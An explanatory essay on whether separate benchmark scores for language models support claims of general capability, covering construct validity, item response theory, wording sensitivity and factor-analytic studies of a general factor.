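# Whether separate capability tests add up to a theory of how language models generalise

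## The question and the background it needs

Capability evaluation is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to establish what an AI model can do. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, it relies mostly on standardised tests, or benchmarks. Developers usually release a new model with a table of scores in areas such as mathematics, programming, science and office work. Readers usually average these scores into one number or treat the whole table as a sign of general intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether the scores support these interpretations, and much of the disagreement is about when success at one task counts as evidence about another.

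### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets these numbers, beginning with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next word fragment in a very large body of text and code while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

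Because training happens in these stages, a model can reach the same score in two different ways. It may do well on a chemistry test because pretraining gave it knowledge and habits of reasoning that are useful in many subjects. Or its developer may have bought a large set of chemistry problems and trained the model on them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider who sees only the score usually cannot tell which happened.

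### Benchmarks, batteries and the score matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), a critique of current practice, similarly defines it as one or more datasets paired with an evaluation metric, and adds that the pair is meant to represent a task or a set of capabilities. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, consists of 132 changes to real open-source software. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently of their developers, explains that an attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check. Partial credit would produce higher scores from the same attempts and might change how the models rank.

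A battery is several benchmarks taken together as evidence about the same models. Its results form a score matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented example, with scores in per cent.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 35 |
| Model C | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Model D | 20 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

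The row averages are 70, 55, 45 and 25. Model A comes first on every test and Model D last, and a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Statisticians speak of a general factor when they see this pattern. The one exception to the order is that Model B, which beats Model C on three tests, loses to it on office work.

A fifth column, for running a café, would be blank because nobody has tried any of the four models at it. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Most of the disagreement about test batteries is over what the first four columns allow anyone to infer about the fifth.

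### A battery read as intelligence

The best-known current battery of this kind is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5, launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Index as "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", but warns that it has limitations and may not apply directly to every use. The firm's page on a model that Anthropic released in November, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, shows a score of 65 and first place among 74 models under the unqualified heading "Intelligence".

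The individual scores behind such a number are uneven. When version 5 came out, Artificial Analysis found that no model led on all nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, 58, and led on three; five other models led on the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with a total of 46, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a test of hard academic questions on which Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Scores can also move in opposite directions from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index over its predecessor but lost three on a separate index of coding agents.

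Which model ranks first can depend on the choice of tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose the fields where they expected frontier models to matter most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on these tasks, but it ranks second on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2.

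Public claims of general intelligence have grown bolder over the same months, though they draw on more than leaderboards. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used one that requires an AI to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealings with other people. He judged Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" there because its abilities are jagged, meaning that many tasks include areas where it still falls well behind people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an earlier and cruder example of jaggedness: AI performed at gold-medal level at the International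 Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time.

Benchmarks themselves are also disputed. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an interview published by Quanta Magazine in October 2026, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable. The magazine's introduction gives two examples of their influence on the field. In 1987 a speech-to-text benchmark from the American defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped to bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012 a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, helped to end the slump. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) collects the critics' objections: competition encourages gaming, researchers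 build models that exploit accidents of the test data, and results often fail to transfer from the benchmark to the world. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already objected, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, to presenting any finite set of tests as a measure of general ability.

### The inference in four steps

The path from a table of scores to a claim of general intelligence has four steps, which people often take in one stride.

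1. Each score reflects a capability.
2. The capabilities vary together from model to model, so there is a general capability.
3. The general capability causes the scores.
4. It will therefore show on tasks that nobody has tested.

In the invented matrix, step 1 goes from "Model A scored 80 on this mathematics test" to "Model A is good at mathematics". The second claim goes beyond the recorded result because it describes a capability of the model, not just its performance on one occasion. Artificial Analysis found, for example, that the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

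Step 2 goes from a pattern in the columns to a thing that the models have in different amounts. The pattern is a fact about this set of models and tests, and inferring the thing from it is a substantial further claim. Step 3 treats the thing as a cause. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A school could average them into a stable score, but whatever that score measured would not be the cause of either. Step 4 extends the causal claim from the test battery to running a café. This step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, since a real and general capability might contribute little to running a café, or a lack of something else might cancel its effect.

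### Three things "the results add up" can mean

People who say that benchmark results add up may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that one number makes a convenient summary. A summary is good if it loses little information, which we can calculate. Suppose we keep only the averages of the invented matrix and estimate each cell by adding the model's average to the test's average and subtracting the overall average, 48.75. The estimates miss the true scores by five or six points on average, which is respectable. The largest error is for Model B on office work, where the method gives 55 + 40 − 48.75 = 46.25 and the real score is 35. Model C's estimate on the same test is 36.25 and its real score is 45, so the summary puts the two models in the wrong order on the test where they break the pattern. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and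 Certificate* proposes asking of any benchmark which property survives, "the ordering, the level, or the construct", where the construct is the quality the test is supposed to measure. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need only the ordering, while a hospital deciding whether a model is good enough also needs the level.

A stronger claim is that the scores have a common cause, some property that raises a model's score on every test when the model has more of it. Averaging the scores cannot establish this, because the average would be just as convenient without a common cause. Epoch AI, which publishes a combined index, lists the matter among its open questions and offers two possible answers. There may be an underlying factor of general capability, akin to IQ in people. Or companies may work hard on every domain before each release, buying training data for one after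 another, in which case there is "no deeper explanation" for why the scores rise together.

For anyone who wants to use a model for something new, the most important claim is the prediction about untested tasks, the blank column. That prediction can be made without assuming a common cause. If companies improve every domain they care about in parallel, a forecaster can expect the next domain they care about to improve too. But that forecast depends on what companies choose to do, and it gives no guidance about a task that no company has thought to train for. A forecast based on a general capability would cover that task as well, if the capability exists and the task uses it. Evidence for one of the three claims therefore does not automatically support the others.

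### Three kinds of generalisation

A prediction is bolder the more the new task differs from the old ones. Generalisation means success on cases or tasks that differ from those a model was trained on, and they can differ in three broad ways.

The mildest form of generalisation is success on new questions of the same kind, such as fresh problems from the same examiners. Machine learning researchers have long tested for this by holding some of the data back from training. It is also the safest inference from a benchmark score. On a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, discussed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He argued that, unless there has been outright cheating, a high score means the model can answer other self-contained questions of that sort. The benchmark was not designed to measure how much this helps a working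 scientist.

A shifted version of a test keeps the task but changes its circumstances, such as the wording, language, length, or mix of easy and hard cases. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI helped to develop, a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it cannot see. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in little-used programming languages as in common ones, which is good evidence that they are robust to that particular shift.

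The most demanding kind of generalisation is success on a different task from those in training. Epoch AI has a benchmark of puzzles from a game it keeps secret, and models have improved on it even though their developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. Some ability therefore seems to carry over between tasks. According to the same account, the degree of generalisation is less clear for tasks further from the training data, especially where success is harder to verify.

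All three kinds are defined by how far a task is from the training data, but a buyer or regulator usually knows only how far it is from the tests. These two distances can differ a great deal. A café task that looks nothing like the four columns of the matrix may closely resemble something in Model C's training data, in which case success at it would show little generalisation.

### What a theory of generalisation must supply

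A summary of test results needs only the scores, but a theory of generalisation must use facts about the training, the model and the task to predict which untested tasks a model will succeed at, and explain why. This requires a measure of how similar tasks are that does not come from the scores the theory is supposed to predict.

It is hard to judge how far a benchmark result extends to other tasks. On the Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks there, accepted that a model which does a benchmark's tasks can do very similar ones, but asked what counts as very similar. His example was GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI hoped would provide an early indicator of automation. He said scores had risen a long way without a matching change in productivity statistics. Burnham replied that the tasks are self-contained, with the documents supplied and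 a single report to hand in, and are more like fixing one bug than holding down a software job. This is a sensible explanation of the gap and a small piece of theory, because Burnham identifies the feature of the tasks that limits what can be inferred from the scores, which could not have been found by averaging them.

The two also discussed whether combining enough benchmarks could produce a test for AGI. Burnham thought it possible but very expensive, and said that the "magic ingredient" behind any such collection would be generalisation, meaning that doing well on one task is strong evidence of doing well on another. He suggested keeping two unlike benchmarks hidden, say one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improve on both at once. He acknowledged that a laboratory might happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles one of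 them. Adamczewski had a more basic doubt, that generalisation might turn out to be many separate things, in which case skill at an unfamiliar video game would be little evidence of skill at the office work.

For the blank column, the row averages suggest that Model B would run a better café than Model C, but the office-work column suggests the reverse. To choose between these predictions, a forecaster has to know whether, for models with these training histories, running a café is more like office work or more like the rest of the battery. The sixteen numbers in the matrix do not contain that information.

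## What a single score says about a capability

Step 1 of the inference, from a score to a capability, can fail for ordinary reasons. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that its designers offer as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 of these questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to answer 666 of them. Their scoring rule counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model could not have scored above 33.4%, regardless of its knowledge. They also ran bAbI, an older set of reading puzzles, and told the models to reply in a single word. For 52 of the 1,000 puzzles, the correct answer was a two-word route, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

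Desai and colleagues noticed the bAbI problem and dropped that benchmark from their analysis. In both cases, though, the score is an accurate record of what happened and a misleading description of what the model can do. Both scores lack what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. They have argued about how to establish it since the 1950s.

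### How psychologists validate a test

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways of justifying a test. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome. An employer might use a block-handling test because it predicts job performance, without caring about blocks. A test has concurrent validity if its scores correlate with another measurement taken at about the same time, and content validity if its items systematically sample the behaviour the tester cares about. Construct validity is needed when no outside measure or list of tasks fully defines the quality being tested, as with anxiety or intelligence.

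Their main example is an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost not at all with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety predicts the first two results, and the near absence of correlation with social class or vocational aims is hard to explain if X measures ambition.

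On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of these relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). Temperature shows how such a network can grow. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, then noticed that a column of mercury expanded roughly in step with it. The mercury turned out to be more consistent than the feeling, and by the time the kinetic theory of gases explained why it moved, people trusted the thermometer over touch.

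A similar network for "mathematical reasoning" in a language model would include the claims that a model with more of it does better on new problems as well as old ones, and keeps its advantage when the numbers get larger or the names in a problem change. The phrase has some content because each claim could turn out false. Psychologists themselves often fail to meet this demanding standard. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

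Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the scores. Agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait is convergent evidence, and weaker agreement between measures of different traits is discriminant evidence. Both are necessary because people's scores depend on how they respond to the method as well as on the trait. For example, two questionnaires may agree because the same people tick "yes" to everything.

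A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. In data from the 1930s, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of an ordinary mental test that used a similar kind of task. Memory for names and faces, for example, correlated about as strongly with general learning ability as with sense of humour. The data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait.

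### Three theories behind the same answers

Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a capability, rather than just a count, has already adopted a theory of what capability is, as Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They set out several theories of capability, all first developed for human test-takers.

The simplest, classical test theory, is the one behind nearly every published benchmark average. It splits an observed score φ into a true score θ and an error ε:

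φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and does not depend on θ, so the average score over many equivalent tests approaches the true score. In practice, the evaluator uses the fraction of questions answered correctly, which treats every question as equally informative.

Item response theory drops that last assumption. Its common two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer to question i as

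P(correct) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty, the ability level at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination aᵢ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Evaluators estimate a and b from the answers of many models, and some also use the formula to build combined indices.

Suppose a test has four questions, all of difficulty 0. The first two have a discrimination of 2, and the last two have a discrimination of 0.5. Model A solves only the first two questions, and model B solves only the last two (neither model is from the earlier matrix). Both score 50%, so classical test theory treats them as equal.

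To estimate ability under the two-parameter formula, find the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. This is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers, each weighted by its discrimination, equals the observed weighted number. A's weighted total is 2 + 2 = 4 out of a possible 5, which gives the equation

4σ(2θ) + σ(0.5θ) = 4

and a solution of about +0.86. B's weighted total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the same equation with 1 on the right gives about −0.86. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 across models, two models with identical scores are now 1.7 standard deviations apart. The size of the gap depends on one more choice. When Jo and Wilson estimate question parameters, they assume in advance that abilities follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that assumption would pull these two estimates in to about ±0.5.

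Whether A deserves its lead depends on why the last two questions discriminate poorly. They may be badly written, in which case B was probably lucky. Or they may test an ability that the rest of the battery covers poorly, so models that are strong elsewhere have little advantage on them. B would then have a real ability that the formula gives little weight. The four answers are compatible with both explanations.

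A skill-mastery model, which psychometricians call a cognitive diagnostic model, replaces the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. Somebody must first decide which skills each question needs. Jo and Wilson's example is 3 + 4 − 1, which needs addition and subtraction. Write Sₖ = 1 if the model has skill k and qᵢₖ = 1 if question i needs it. In the strictest version the product

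ηᵢ = ∏ₖ Sₖ^qᵢₖ

equals 1 only when the model has every skill the question needs. The chance of a correct answer is then 1 − sᵢ if ηᵢ = 1 and gᵢ if ηᵢ = 0, where sᵢ is the chance of a slip and gᵢ the chance of a lucky guess. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 25%, a model that can add but not subtract gets the question right a quarter of the time. A looser version lets any one of the listed skills suffice.

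If the first two questions in the invented test need arithmetic and the last two need careful reading, then under this theory, A is the model that can calculate and B is the model that can read, but the theory doesn't rank them.

| | Questions solved | Average score | Two-parameter ability | Skills (if questions 1–2 need arithmetic and 3–4 reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 50% | +0.86 | Arithmetic only |
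| B | 3 and 4 | 50% | −0.86 | Reading only |

The invented case is extreme. When Jo and Wilson applied the theories to seven real models, averages and item response estimates mostly ranked the models in the same order. The theories differed more in how they interpreted the scores. In one skill-mastery analysis, the only way to explain poor answers on a film-recommendation task was to give the models low scores for social reasoning. When a richer analysis of the same answers added world knowledge as a skill, the social reasoning scores rose markedly, so the models' apparent weakness at social reasoning was partly a result of which skills the first analysis included.

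### What happened when the questions changed their wording

All these theories treat whatever they leave out as random error, which a longer test averages away. Jo and Wilson think this is roughly reasonable for people and wrong for language models, whose success can depend on how a question is phrased. They add a term to the classical formula:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the boost or penalty from the particular wording xᵢ. If a benchmark's author writes each question once, in a single style, a model that suits the style gains on question after question, and extra questions by the same author do not cancel the gain.

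To see how large this term can be, they tested seven open models of between one and seven billion parameters on eight tasks. The tasks were mostly simple to state, such as choosing which of two words rhymes with a third or which of two sentences is sarcastic. For each question they drew 20 rewordings from a collection that human annotators had checked, and they also shuffled the answer options where it made sense. A model's average score on the original wording was up to 15 percentage points higher or lower than its average over the rewordings. On the rhyming task, for example, the original wording lowered one Llama model's score but raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model.

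Some rankings changed too. On questions about causation, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than their larger counterparts with the original wording but lower across the rewordings. Performance on single questions typically varied by 10 to 50 points around its average. Some of that variation is chance, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary even when the wording stays the same.

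These models are small and well behind current ones. A preliminary run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, with five rewordings per question, found gaps of roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions. These numbers should not be applied to the models of late 2026. But models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart, and a developer who tests one wording can't tell whether the wording caused the difference.

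### What benchmark designers offer as evidence

A designer could anticipate many of these problems and show that they don't invalidate the score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often designers do this. From 46,114 papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, they selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each paper.

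Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only about two in five benchmarks therefore gave a widely agreed definition. About half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

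The choice of questions can limit what a score shows as much as a vague definition of the capability can. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark. Contestants have no calculators, so the examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers, even if everyone agrees that AIME tests mathematics.

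Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers present it as a probe of informal reasoning and say that its difficulty comes from combining reading comprehension with logical reasoning. A wrong answer could come from a failure in either, or from an arithmetic slip, which the designers tried to rule out by giving their own model a calculator. Later researchers wrote new questions in the same style and found that scores dropped significantly, probably because the originals were in some models' training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but that interpreting it as a measure of logical reasoning is problematic. This may be the most useful conclusion in the review because it treats validity as a property of a claim about the score, and the same score can support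 one claim but not another.

The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many on current leaderboards. A designer who published no evidence of validity may still have built a good test, but the review shows that readers would have to take this on trust for about half of these benchmarks.

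### Whether the labels pick out different things

Researchers can check published arguments for validity against results. Desai and colleagues adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to do this, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which 48 gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by labels such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal (declining harmful requests). If benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

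Apart from summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels often agreed with each other as well as benchmarks with the same label did. The researchers then repeated the comparison with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted an item response formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so different labels gave no reason to expect that a model would need different abilities for the two tests.

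The method can detect when benchmarks measure different abilities. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other combination of labels.

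Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, since those with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. The tests may be poor, or "bias" may cover several unrelated things. The evidence is clearer for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One type of question is who is strong, Maria or John, given only that they go to the gym together, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report this accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model.

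Campbell and Fiske's worry about methods also proved justified. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Part of this may be due to the sample, because nearly all the refusal benchmarks use another language model as the judge and hardly any of the others do. Separating format from concept properly would require testing every concept in every format, as Campbell and Fiske asked.

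Reasoning and knowledge may still be separate capabilities. The researchers chose the labels themselves, based on what the original papers said, and the labels are broad. They also did not control for a general ability that might raise all the scores and hide real differences. Even so, given their result, anyone who claims that a model has improved at reasoning in particular because its score on a reasoning benchmark went up needs evidence beyond the benchmark's name.

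### When the test is the task

Many benchmark users would say they never wanted to measure a construct. A hospital that wants discharge summaries can have doctors grade a model's drafts for 300 of its own cases and count how many are acceptable, without deciding whether the model has "clinical reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl allowed for this when they wrote that, if a test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself".

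The reply is sound, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, help to show how far it goes. They are philosophers of science who treat every conclusion from a benchmark as the product of a measurement and some assumptions, and ask which assumptions each kind of conclusion needs. The least demanding conclusion is that a model will do as well on new cases from the same source. It follows, to a good approximation, if three conditions hold:

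- the test cases played no part in building the model;
- they are independent draws from the same population as the future cases;
- there are enough of them.

The third condition can be checked with arithmetic. On 132 pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. None of the three conditions refers to a capability, and Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that little explicit measurement theory is needed here.

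The reply usually fails on the second condition. The hospital's future cases will resemble its past ones until it opens a new ward or changes its record system. Even small changes can matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a replication of the image benchmark ImageNet in which researchers collected new pictures by the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking would be little help to the hospital, which needs the error rate itself. Most public benchmarks are already in a weaker position than the hospital's test, since fewer than a tenth of those Bean and colleagues reviewed consist of complete real-world tasks.

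A second version of the reply relies on correlation instead of a work sample, like the employer with the blocks. If a benchmark has predicted customer satisfaction in the past, a company can use it to predict satisfaction without knowing why it works. Jo and Wilson agree that success in use is the final test, and they do not object to rough scores for quick comparisons during development. But they argue that such scores still involve assumptions about which differences are noise, and that these assumptions cause problems when somebody reuses the score for another purpose. The company can also calculate a correlation only for outcomes it has already measured.

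For a task that nobody has tried, neither version is available. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of a school counsellor who has to forecast how a student will behave in situations for which no correlation with test X exists, and who must therefore reason from what psychologists know about anxiety in general. A buyer who wants a model to run a café is in the same position, but with much less general knowledge to draw on. To support a claim about a capability of this kind, Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, along with test data covering the behaviour the theory connects to it. They doubt that tests designed for people can simply be applied to language models, and say it is still unclear how "cognition" in these models works. The buyer could instead give the model a trial week, which would fill in one cell of the blank column and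 require no theory beyond the assumption that later weeks will be similar.

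## What it means that scores rise and fall together

Step 2 of the inference, from many capabilities to one general capability, relies on a pattern that psychologists have known since 1904. That year Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. This pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, is called the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a single latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from the scores rather than observe directly, and named it g, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the pattern has since appeared across many test batteries and populations, and that one component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

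The invented score matrix for Models A to D has a positive manifold too. A correlation of 1 means two columns rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Mathematics and science correlate at 0.99, science and office work at 0.71, and the other four pairs fall in between. All six correlations are positive even though Model B scores poorly on office work, because a positive manifold is a tendency across a group of models and allows exceptions.

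### From correlations to a factor

Principal component analysis is the simpler of the two main ways to condense a table of correlations. The analyst first rescales every test so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1, which gives a battery of p tests a total variance of p. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. That sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table. Dividing the eigenvalue by p gives the share of variance that the component "explains". Each later component captures as much as possible of the variance left over by the earlier ones.

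The arithmetic is easy when every pair of tests has the same correlation r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√p each. The plain sum of the rescaled scores has a variance of p from the tests themselves and p(p − 1)r from the pairs, and the weights divide this total by p. Therefore

largest eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1)r

If every pair of twelve tests correlated at 0.79, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, or 81% of the variance. Real benchmarks come close to this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026, and found 96 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) with results on all twelve of its benchmarks. The benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, and the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. The eigenvalues differ because the 0.79 is an average of correlations between rankings,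 while the 9.53 comes from correlations between the scores themselves, which must have averaged slightly less.

Saying that one component explains 79% of the variance is almost the same as saying that the tests correlate at about 0.79. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/p, where p is the number of tests. This share gets closer to r as p grows. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how large the correlations are, rather than what causes them.

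Factor analysis goes a little further because it separates what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With a single factor, the model is

zⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where zⱼ is a language model's rescaled score on test j and g is its position on the factor. The loading λⱼ describes how closely the test follows the factor, and eⱼ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, any two tests should correlate at the product of their loadings, and the factor should account for λⱼ² of the variance on test j. The analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations as closely as possible.

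Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, fitted a model of this kind to 156 language models and ten benchmarks, again with data from Artificial Analysis. The loadings ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The formula implies that these two benchmarks correlate at 0.943 × 0.768 = 0.72. The squares of the ten loadings sum to 7.50, so the factor accounts for 75% of the total variance. It accounts for 89% of the variance on GPQA Diamond but only 59% on Humanity's Last Exam.

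An analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep. Even random numbers produce factors, because unrelated columns correlate a little by chance when the table has few rows. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, sets a cutoff. The analyst generates many random tables the same size as the real one and keeps a real factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones in the same position. For a table the size of Zhu's, the cutoffs are 1.79 for the first factor and 1.57 for the second. His first two eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91, so he kept one factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also kept one.

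### One factor, three, five or eight

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early ones. In one of them, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on roughly thirty tasks and found that scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. They settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for only 33% of the variance that the tasks shared. The three-factor model fitted the data worse than psychologists normally accept, which the researchers had expected with so few language models.

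In 2024 Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard of open models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models' scores on the twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73. The researchers first tried to group the tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but no version fitted the data acceptably. They had more success with a general factor that influenced every test and accounted for 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

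Kearns used the same leaderboard but a different set of 19 tasks, which correlated at 0.64 on average. Parallel analysis supported keeping five factors, although one of them accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Maimon and colleagues, whose 2026 study Zhu summarises, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

A single factor has also appeared in tests of creativity, where people's abilities are fairly specialised. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 creativity datasets, grouped into six domains such as humour, storytelling and science. One factor, which they call c, accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six domain averages. On five tasks that people had also done, creativity was more general across tasks in the models than in the people.

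| Study | Models | Tests | How the analysts chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | About 30 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 2, one of them general |
| Kearns | Large leaderboard sample | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and a variance threshold | 8 |
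| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domain averages | Parallel analysis | 1 |

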